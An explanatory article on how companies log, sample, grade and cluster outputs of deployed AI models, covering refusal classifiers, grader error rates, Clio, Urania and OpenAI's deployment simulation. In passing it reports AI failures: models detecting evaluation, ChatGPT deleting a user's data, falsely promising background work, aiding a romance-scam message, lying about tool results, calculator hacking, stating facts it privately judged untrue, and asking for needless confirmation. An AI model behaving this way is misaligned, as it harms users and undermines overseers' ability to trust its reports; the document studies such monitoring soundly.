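# Logging and auditing the outputs of deployed AI models

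## What does a log of model outputs contain, and why is it kept?

A large language model generates text in response to text. Most people use one that runs on a company's servers, either through a chat app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. The company can keep a log of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, along with metadata such as the time, the account and the model version. Engineers use the log to find out why answers got worse, safety staff to look for misuse, investigators to reconstruct an accident, and researchers to gather text for training the next model.

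Testing before release cannot replace this record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It points out that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings, that a model may respond differently to the same input given twice, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. It also finds that best practice and common terminology in the field are still immature. The terminology matters because companies use words like "logging" and "data use" loosely to mean storing a conversation, having a person or a program review it, or training a model on it, and these acts have very different consequences for the people in the conversations.

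### One request, from prompt to feedback

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant why a test keeps failing. Before her question reaches the model, the assistant's software puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains hidden instructions that might set the assistant's role, the length of its answers and the tools it may use. The software also adds the earlier conversation and perhaps the open file. The model then writes a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that the user often never sees. It may call a tool, here a command that reruns the test, and the software sends the result back to the model. The model then writes an answer. Everything the model has generated up to this point is the raw output.

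A classifier, a program that assigns labels to text, may check the question, the answer as it is generated, or both, and may stop the exchange. The post-processed output is what reaches the programmer after filtering, summarizing and formatting. She reads it and clicks thumbs down. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls, repeats this process many times, and the whole sequence of messages, calls and results is its trajectory.

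| Step | Content a log can hold | Metadata a log can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | User's message, earlier turns, attached files | Time, account, conversation ID, input length |
| Hidden instructions | System prompt, descriptions of the tools | Prompt version, model requested, settings for randomness and effort |
| Reasoning trace | Full text, or a summary | Length |
| Tool calls | Arguments sent, results returned | Tool name, call ID, error type |
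| Raw output | Everything the model generated | Model that answered, length, reason it stopped |
| Filter decision | The text that the filter held back | Classifier label, policy category, any substitute model |
| Post-processed output | The text as delivered | Status code, response time |
| User feedback | Written comment | Thumbs up or down, suggestion accepted or rejected |

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software emits, defines names for many of these fields in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The conventions require only the type of operation and the provider in every record. They recommend also recording the model that answered (which can differ from the model requested), the reason it stopped and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Recording messages, system instructions, tool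 arguments and tool results is opt-in. The conventions are not yet stable, and OpenTelemetry has since moved them to their own repository. They describe the call from the customer's side, so the logged output is what the service returned, after any filtering by the provider.

Logging is more complicated for AI agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, compares logging methods by where, what and how they record. It has a separate metric for recording reasoning, and a method that captures only prompts, responses and visible actions does not meet it. The records of an agent's work may also be split between companies. GitLab, whose platform developers use to store and build software, gives each request to its AI features a correlation ID. According to GitLab's *Logs for self-hosted models*, this ID appears across GitLab's own components but not in the model provider's logs,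 so an engineer needs another way to match a complaint to the provider's record.

### Why both versions of the output matter

A log that keeps only the text delivered to users can make a model's failure look like a refusal. Suppose a model receives the same request for working malware twice. The first time, it declines. The second time, it starts to write the code, but a classifier cuts it off and the user gets a short notice that the service cannot help. In both cases, the log would show only a message declining to help.

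In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests for malware, the model declines 900 and starts writing the malware in the other 100, and the filter stops 95 of those. The raw output contains 100 failures, but the delivered text contains only 5. Anyone who reads only the delivered text will think the model is twenty times safer than it is, and will probably discover the mistake when the company offers the same model without that filter or when someone finds a phrasing that the filter misses.

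Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier declines an API request to one of several Claude models, the customer's software receives an ordinary success response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy category such as "cyber" or "bio". For most of these models, the customer can have the API pass the declined request to a different Claude model within the same call. If the customer asked for the reply in one piece and the classifier stopped it partway through, the response omits the unfinished draft, and the substitute model answers without seeing it. The only trace of the draft is an entry in the usage record giving the name of the model that declined and the number of tokens it had produced. The customer's log can therefore show that a draft existed and how long it was, but not its text, which only Anthropic is in a position to keep.

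When a reply is streamed, or sent piece by piece, part of it has already gone out when the first model declines. The substitute model continues from that partial text, so the answer contains output from both models. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later turns of the conversation straight to the substitute. Those turns carry no handoff marker because no model declined them, so an analyst who goes by the model named in the request would credit the answers to the wrong model.

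Refusals are also hard to count. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* says that monitoring based only on error rates will miss classifier stops, because they arrive as successful responses. Refusals by the model itself arrive as ordinary text, so a person or program has to read the text to find them. An earlier Anthropic billing guide for one model, Claude Fable 5, described both kinds as arriving with the "refusal" stop reason. Because the two accounts conflict, anyone comparing refusal counts over time needs to know which one applied to each record.

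Filters also block harmless content by mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work can trigger the "cyber" category. To count such errors, a reviewer needs the blocked request or draft, not just the refusal notice.

Raw and delivered text also differ for reasoning. Anthropic's classifiers can decline prompts that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer, and the company directs customers to a summarized version instead, so a customer's log may hold only the summary. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, argues that the reasoning tokens themselves need to be saved, partly because they can help identify attacks on the reasoning process.

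### Five purposes, five different logs

A log used for quality control needs to record settings at least as much as text. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort. From March 26, a bug discarded the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for more than an hour. On April 16, a new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies. Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the faults at first, and the company credits users' reports with the diagnosis. The causes lay in the effort setting, the reasoning carried along in the history, and the hidden instructions, so none was visible in the delivered text. The diagnosis also took weeks. By April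 7, when Anthropic reversed the effort change, a thirty-day log would have reached back only to March 8 and contained no sessions from before the change for comparison.

To detect misuse, a provider needs to log prompts, outputs, classifier labels and an identifier that links requests from the same account, since each request in a harmful series may look harmless by itself. OpenAI keeps API customers' logs for up to 30 days by default, so it presumably considers that long enough in ordinary cases.

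Incident investigation asks for the most. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) made an early case for activity logs, on the ground that they let investigators tie an agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices after something has gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives a fuller list:

- the prompts, and outside material such as web pages that the model read
- the reasoning traces and planned actions
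- the final actions and outputs
- timestamps, location data, anonymized user and session identifiers, and an identifier for each model or component

When a system contains several models, the logs of all of them can matter. Even the full set of logs may be incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the firm deploying a model may not be able to monitor all the context that users supplied.

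Nobody can determine in advance how long to keep logs for such investigations. An attacker may plant instructions in an agent's memory a little at a time, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that a six-month legal minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices the compromise. But an investigator's ideal log is far larger and more revealing than the other purposes require, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that retention policies weigh completeness against storage costs and privacy.

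A log kept for retraining needs to contain the text, and it is much more useful if it also shows which answers users accepted, rejected or corrected. It must record whether the user or customer allowed this use, but it does not need the user's name. The log has to last only until someone copies the text into a training set, and deleting the log afterwards does not delete that copy.

A log kept as a legal record needs to show which system acted, when, and what it did, in a form that nobody can alter without detection. Statutes and courts set how long the log must be kept, but the rules may require little detail about its contents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* observes that the provisions behind the six-month minimum prescribe no specific fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory, or tasks that one agent delegates to another. Standards bodies are trying to fill in some of the detail.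 ISO/IEC's final-draft standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, offers common requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems.

### Storing, reviewing and training

OpenAI's terms for API customers show how far these acts come apart. By default OpenAI keeps an abuse-monitoring log, which may contain prompts, responses and derived metadata such as classifier outputs, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where the company reasonably needs it to protect its services or other people. Separately it stores what it calls application state, the data that a feature needs in order to work. Here the clock depends on the feature. OpenAI stores a response generated in the background for roughly ten minutes so that the customer can collect it, audio output for an hour, responses from its main interface for 30 days by default, and saved conversations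 until the customer deletes them. One exchange can thus sit in two stores with two expiry dates. OpenAI trains on neither unless the customer opts in, a rule in force since March 1, 2023. (Consumer chat apps have training settings of their own.)

Review varies independently of both. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs, but no human reviews it unless the law requires it. OpenAI also offers automated safety monitoring to customers with zero data retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after answering, apart from stated exceptions. For this monitoring, the customer has to set up its own storage.

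Training is the hardest use to separate from keeping a log, because it requires a source of text. But a company could copy the conversations it is permitted to use into a training set, delete the log, and train the model without any employee reading them.

Bugs are harder to diagnose when engineers can't easily review stored outputs. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, at the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that internal privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent in as feedback. This kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.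 However, Anthropic puts more of the blame on its own reliance on noisy evaluations.

### Logging only the metadata

A company can also leave the text out of its engineering logs. GitLab's *LLM logging*, a guide for its developers, forbids them to log user inputs, or complete prompts that contain user data, without explicit permission. The log includes sensitive fields only when a switch is on. In GitLab's documentation, a sample entry for a failed chat request gives the time, the address of the request, the error code and the programming error that caused the failure, but shows the query as "[FILTERED]".

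The usage data that GitLab collects by default similarly consists of prompt lengths, the model used, status codes and response times. For code suggestions, it also includes the programming language, the editor, how many suggestions users accepted or rejected, and how long each stayed on screen. GitLab keeps chat and workflow history on GitLab.com to prevent abuse, so "metadata only" applies only to its engineering logs and usage data.

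Logs that hold only metadata, such as status codes and token counts, are enough to diagnose a crash or spot a slow server. They can also show that users began rejecting more suggestions on the day a new model arrived, but not why. A reply with a few stray Thai characters or a confident wrong answer has a normal status code and an unremarkable length. Half-written malware would leave at most a label and a token count in the log.

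In *Opt-In Setting for AI Interactions Data Collection*, GitLab's product team concluded that thumbs up or down and written comments did not give it enough information to reproduce problems, evaluate models or build regression tests, which check that an old fault has not come back. The team proposed a setting, off by default, that lets a customer's administrator share full content. GitLab now offers such a setting, which covers prompts, responses, tool calls and their results, along with session IDs that connect them to feedback. GitLab commits to using the data for debugging and service improvement, and not for training. It leaves out usernames and email addresses but does not remove identifying details that users typed into their prompts.

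By the proposal's estimate, 15% to 25% of paying customers would opt in. Their conversations would let engineers reproduce the faults these customers encounter, but would be a poor guide to how common a fault is among everyone else, since the firms that decline may well have the most sensitive code and may use the assistant for different work.

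## How are failures found among millions of logged conversations?

To estimate a fault's prevalence, the share of outputs in real use that show it, a company has to check every output in a random sample from its log. The rarer the fault, the more outputs someone has to read.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose that a share p of all outputs shows a failure and that reviewers read n outputs drawn at random. Each output is clean with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

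1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs in 1 output in 10,000, reading 1,000 randomly chosen outputs gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one example. Reading 10,000 raises the chance to 63%, and reading 30,000 raises it to 95%.

Reviewers often find no failures in a sample, and the same formula then gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is the rate p at which a sample of n outputs would contain no failures 5% of the time, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 outputs, they can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service that gives 10 million answers a day could still produce up to about 10,000 failures daily. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, reviewers would have to read about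 3 million outputs and find no failures.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognize every failure they read and that the outputs are independent. But a single account may send thousands of nearly identical requests, and 3,000 outputs from such traffic contain much less information than 3,000 from different people.

Whether a company samples individual outputs or whole conversations also affects how common a failure appears. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, used both methods. For some analyses, it sampled individual outputs and kept the latest one from each conversation, which gives long conversations more weight. For others, it sampled whole conversations, which weights them equally. A failure that begins only after fifty turns would look more common under the first method, so a prevalence figure is hard to interpret unless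 the company states which method it used.

### Graders and their errors

No company can have people read millions of outputs, so graders do most of the checking. A grader is a model or classifier that labels whether an output shows a given failure. It will miss some failures and flag some clean outputs, and when failures are rare, the false flags can outnumber the correct ones.

If 10 of 100,000 outputs contain a failure, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean outputs will flag 9 failures and about 100 clean outputs. Only about one in twelve of those 109 flags is correct, so reporting the number of flags as the number of failures overstates the prevalence about elevenfold. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add only one correct flag, while cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01% would remove about 90 incorrect ones.

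Tests of the grader can easily miss this. Developers have good reason to include many failures in a test set, since a representative set would contain almost none. But if half the outputs in the test set were failures, 99.9% of the same grader's flags would be correct.

A company that knows its grader's error rates can correct for them. Let q be the share of outputs the grader flags, s the share of real failures it catches, and f the share of clean outputs it wrongly flags. The flags come partly from failures and partly from clean outputs:

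q = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for the true rate p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

In the example, q is 0.00109, f is 0.001 and s is 0.9. The formula gives 0.00009 / 0.899, or about 0.0001, which matches the true rate of 10 per 100,000.

The estimate depends heavily on f. If the company had measured f as 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the formula would give 21 failures per 100,000. If it had measured 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. To measure f to within 0.01 percentage points, the company would have to label about 400,000 clean outputs by hand, four times as many as it set out to check.

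Having people read the 109 flagged outputs takes much less work. They would confirm 9 failures, and dividing by the 90% catch rate gives an estimate of 10. This calculation doesn't require f, but the company still has to know s, and to measure s it needs examples of the failures its grader misses. Chance also adds some uncertainty, since at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 100,000 outputs will usually contain between 4 and 17 failures.

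Error rates also depend on how the company words the grader's question. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find something to criticize when asked, even in a conversation where Claude behaved properly. The appendix recommends giving the model an explicit "nothing notable" option, or first using a separate classifier to pick out the conversations worth asking about. Otherwise the count can't be corrected, because a grader that always finds a fault flags 100% of both failures and clean outputs, and the correction formula then divides zero by zero.

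### Starting from unhappy users

A grader can look only for failures that someone has described. To find others, a company needs a sign that a conversation went wrong that works without knowing what kind of failure to look for. Sheahan (2026) uses users' reactions as this sign in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog.

OpenAI used reasoning models to review millions of past ChatGPT conversations in several languages, taken only from users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. OpenAI did not tell the reviewing models which failures to expect. They looked for conversations in which the user's sentiment worsened, considered whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change, and supported each diagnosis with quotations. Models then grouped the diagnoses by theme.

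Sheahan reports that conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms, ran the code and lost all their data because ChatGPT had assumed it should delete entire rows. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In a third, it ended eight consecutive turns with the same offer to continue instead of continuing. A grader that scores one answer at a time would probably have passed all eight. Once a judge has described such a pattern, engineers can write a grader for it, or replay old conversations through a new model to see whether it recurs.

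A factor of two is modest for a filter, though. Sheahan gives neither the sample size nor the base rate, so the rate of violations might rise from 1% to 2%, or from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. In the second case, a reader would still have to read about 5,000 unhappy conversations to find each violation. The filter could also miss most violations. If sentiment worsened in a tenth of all conversations, and those were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would contain only 18% of all violations.

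Failures that please the user are likely to be among those missed, because someone who receives flattery, or working instructions for a crime, has no reason to get upset. Two of the published cases involved harm to people outside the conversation, and the judges found both only because the users seemed distressed. ChatGPT had coached one user on how to make a girl cry and polished another user's message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. Sheahan calls the gift-card case a fortunate catch.

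OpenAI also compared the judges with human experts. GPT-5 rated the severity of problems, on a scale from 0 to 7, more accurately than the older o3 model, which did better than o1. GPT-5 was also best at finding real problems without raising false alarms. The test set mixed real traffic with conversations from red-teamers, people who deliberately try to provoke failures, and had a higher proportion of problem cases than ordinary use. The judges may well rank the same way in real traffic, but a smaller share of their flags will be correct.

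The method also passed a sanity check, in which the judges reproduced known differences between models from conversation text alone. For example, they found that GPT-5 had a cooler tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. These differences were common and many users had noticed them, so the check gives less assurance about rare failures.

### Clio and the clustering of conversations

The operators of a spam network may be perfectly content with every answer they get, so a search that starts from unhappy users will pass them by. In December 2024, Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") that looks for what conversations have in common. Tamkin and colleagues describe how it works:

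1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in which language. Each answer is a "facet". The instructions tell the model to leave out names and other private details. Ordinary code handles simple facets like the number of turns.
2. Another model converts the description of the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into clusters of neighbours.
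3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again with instructions to leave out private details.
5. Claude checks the finished summaries, and Clio removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.

Clio then sorts the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse, from a few dozen broad themes down to thousands of narrow ones. One user in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations used to demonstrate Clio, had asked how to make a father character in a Minecraft mod. Clio summarized this in one sentence and placed it in a cluster about video game development. In an ordinary research run, an analyst would see only the cluster. Clio needs stored conversations and a program to review them, but no employee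 has to read them and the run itself trains no model.

At 2024 prices, running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, 3 million conversations would cost less than $1,500.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories, its accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness when writing and sorting such material, and partly to overlapping categories. Because Claude both wrote and sorted the test conversations, those of real users may well be harder to classify. But reviewers also checked Claude's descriptions of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most errors came from long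 conversations on several topics, where Claude had left out some requests.

To audit privacy, a prompted model scored text from a sample of 5,000 conversations on a five-point scale. The model correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final cluster summaries contained any. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be correlated, so several stages might miss the same information.

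### What Clio found

Clio's most distinctive findings were patterns spread across many accounts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement of the tool, reports that in late September 2024 the company discovered a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a grader reading them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Clio also exposed a group of accounts using an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of these accounts. Before the 2024 US elections, it ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting. Most of the activity it removed as a result was ordinary campaign work that its policies prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

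When Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it drops some of the privacy protections described above, including the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* acknowledges this separate version and adds that only a small number of authorized staff can see its results. Tamkin and colleagues write that designated staff read flagged conversations before the company acts, and that it takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

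Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The researchers had Claude score conversations for how concerning they were, then looked for clusters where those scores didn't match the classifiers' results. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal information. They also wrongly flagged ordinary programming questions about networks and security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

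These results complicate the correction formula, which treats the grader's error rates as fixed. If false flags concentrate in particular topics, the overall false-flag rate changes with the mix of users. A surge of job seekers in January could then look like a surge in harmful use. The comparison is also limited because it treats Claude's scores as the truth. Those scores agreed well with human ratings (rank correlation 0.84), but on a sample of only 200 conversations.

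### What has changed since 2024

In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. By then the company had let three outside groups design their own studies: one at Stanford University, one at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions that Claude answered about each conversation, but received only clusters and counts. When clusters reveal violations of its rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

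The pilot showed that the results depend heavily on how the questions are written. For its own studies, Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do that, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review, so they tested their questions on WildChat. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations. Nobody could read the underlying conversations to catch the mistakes. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

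Anthropic also advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. The prompt for naming clusters slightly favours titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to find fault. As a result, ordinary legal guidance may end up under "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging may count as "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. The published accuracy figures apply to topics, not to judgements about how Claude behaved or how a user felt. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with classifiers that have fixed categories, and using the open-ended clusters to show what each category contains.

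It seems right to use clustering to find possible failures and graders to measure how common they are. A cluster called "uncritical sycophancy" is a good reason to write a grader for sycophancy and run it on a random sample, but the cluster's size is poor evidence of how often Claude flatters people.

### Two objections to the method

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio's design does not guarantee privacy. Clio produces free text, which makes formal guarantees hard to apply, so the researchers rely on tests instead. In *Urania*, a paper from Google Research, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object that this kind of protection depends on how well a particular model follows an instruction to omit private details, and may fail with a future version.

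There is some evidence on both sides. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and could not. They did manage to link one cluster to a popular open-source project. On the other hand, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, working with invented medical chats on a local copy of Clio, showed that layered protections of this kind can leak private information about an individual, though less often with Claude models than with some others. Anthropic considers such an attack on its live system possible but impractical, while Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit does not adequately rule it out. (Peter Kairouz of Google is also an author of the *Urania* paper, which proposes a rival method.)

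The other objection is that the same protections hide rare harms. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. If the minimum cluster size were 50 conversations, a run on 250,000 conversations could not give a behaviour rarer than 1 in 5,000 its own cluster. Anthropic merges some of the clusters that are too small to release, so a rare harm may also end up alongside something harmless under a vague title. After the Imperial audit, the company said that it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will protect users better but also hide more rare harms.

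### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what an analysis publishes. Imagine two logs that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. An analysis that involves some randomness should give nearly the same results for both. In the definition that Liu and colleagues use, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of logs x and x′ and every set of possible results E,

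Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0, the factor e^ε is 1.04, so including one conversation can make any published result at most about 4% more likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. The term δ allows a small extra margin. When several steps of an analysis use the same data, their ε values add up, which is why researchers speak of a privacy budget.

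Urania follows the same outline as Clio but adds random noise wherever information about individual conversations could reach the output. A model summarizes each conversation and converts the summary into an embedding. Urania then finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. A model then summarizes the cluster from those keywords alone.

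The last step makes the guarantee hold. Urania's summarizing model is never given the conversations, so however badly it follows instructions, it cannot reveal more about them than the noisy keywords do. Clio's summarizing model is given descriptions of individual conversations, so it has to be relied on to leave out private details.

Liu and colleagues measured how many topics are lost when summaries must meet formal privacy guarantees. They ran Urania, which has these guarantees, and a simplified version of Clio without them on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations. They then calculated the share of topics in the simplified Clio's summaries that also appeared in Urania's.

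| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high setting. Moving from very low to low privacy removed only 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage, which led the researchers to suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. They attribute much of the loss to the clustering algorithm, which places many centres far from any actual conversations when the privacy budget is tight, and they hope that a better algorithm would lose less. A keyword list built by a language model helped somewhat, raising coverage at the low setting from 46% to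 59%.

Even the high setting gives a fairly loose privacy guarantee. Checking the cluster sizes and building the keyword list each add 1 to the privacy budget, so the total ε is about 5, and e^5 is roughly 148.

Among the summaries that survive, a model acting as judge chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because a few frequent keywords make the description tighter. But both methods' summaries were poor, averaging below 1.4 when the judge scored them separately on a scale of 1 to 5.

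Google has since used Urania on conversations with its Gemini assistant. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM ...*, analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. They report about 800 clusters and the share of conversations in each that had any of 21 features, such as a request to change the background. The total privacy budget for all these statistics was ε ≤ 0.04, far stricter than any in the 2025 tests. A large dataset makes this easier because noise that would obscure a cluster of 100 conversations barely affects one of 10,000.

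The study shows that differential privacy can work for describing how people commonly use a product, but it is weaker evidence that the technique can find failures. The researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and among recreational uses they kept only clusters that matched trends already known from the press, social media and blogs. *SHIP* (2026) proposes another method and compares it with five existing differentially private methods, including Urania.

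Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it protects frequent chatbot users less. Someone who discusses an illness in forty conversations contributes forty records, and the protection weakens with each one. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem. They also note that their method does not address the risks of collecting the conversations, since the provider still holds the full log.

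Differential privacy thus answers the first objection well but makes the second one worse. By definition, adding or removing one conversation must leave the published results almost unchanged, so a single conversation in which a model helped to plan an attack cannot reliably show up in them, however good the clustering is. The technique suits findings that a company publishes or shares with outsiders. To catch a rare and serious harm, safety staff need results they can trace to a particular conversation and account, and Anthropic's safety runs drop the minimum cluster sizes for this purpose.

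## Can old conversations predict how a new model will fail?

Searching a log finds failures only after users have encountered them, but developers can also use the stored conversations to test a new model before release, because they show what people ask. In deployment simulation, a developer takes the openings of past conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply to each, and examines the replies to predict how often the model will fail. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this method at OpenAI on GPT-5 series models. The forecasts were usually right about which failures would become more common, but the predicted failure rates were on average no more accurate than assuming the new model would fail as often as the old one.

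### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a user once asked ChatGPT four questions about a tax form. The researchers might pick the third question, keep the conversation up to that point, delete everything after it, and let the new model answer instead. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and keep each conversation up to the chosen message.
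2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new failures to their list, freeze the instructions for each grader, and count. If 20 in 100,000 simulated replies show a failure, they forecast 20 in 100,000 after release.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They check whether they missed a kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the direction they forecast, and how far off the forecast was.

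The procedure requires stored conversations and programs that review them. It doesn't involve training a model, but a developer who also trained on the same conversations could spoil the test.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats and conversations from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

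The researchers tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine concerned the model's conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 was the grader both before and after release, which means many of its mistakes would affect both the forecast and the outcome.

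### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already compared each new model with the last one by testing it on real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It publishes the results in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In the 13 cases where a failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, compared with 7 for these deliberately hard prompts.

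The lead over the hard prompts is narrower than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the hard prompts. With smaller changes included, it is 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the results.

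The comparison also covers only nine categories of harmful content, because OpenAI has no hard prompts for the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the simulation's 92% success rate without mentioning this limit. The rate was 84% for large changes across all 20 categories.

### Predicting the rate

A developer also wants to know how common a failure will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement of the method, gives a median error of 1.5 times. At that error, a forecast for a failure with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some much worse, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

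| Failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts it had privately marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

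In the first row, the simulation showed before release that the failure rate would triple. In the last three rows, the old rate predicted the new one better than the forecast did.

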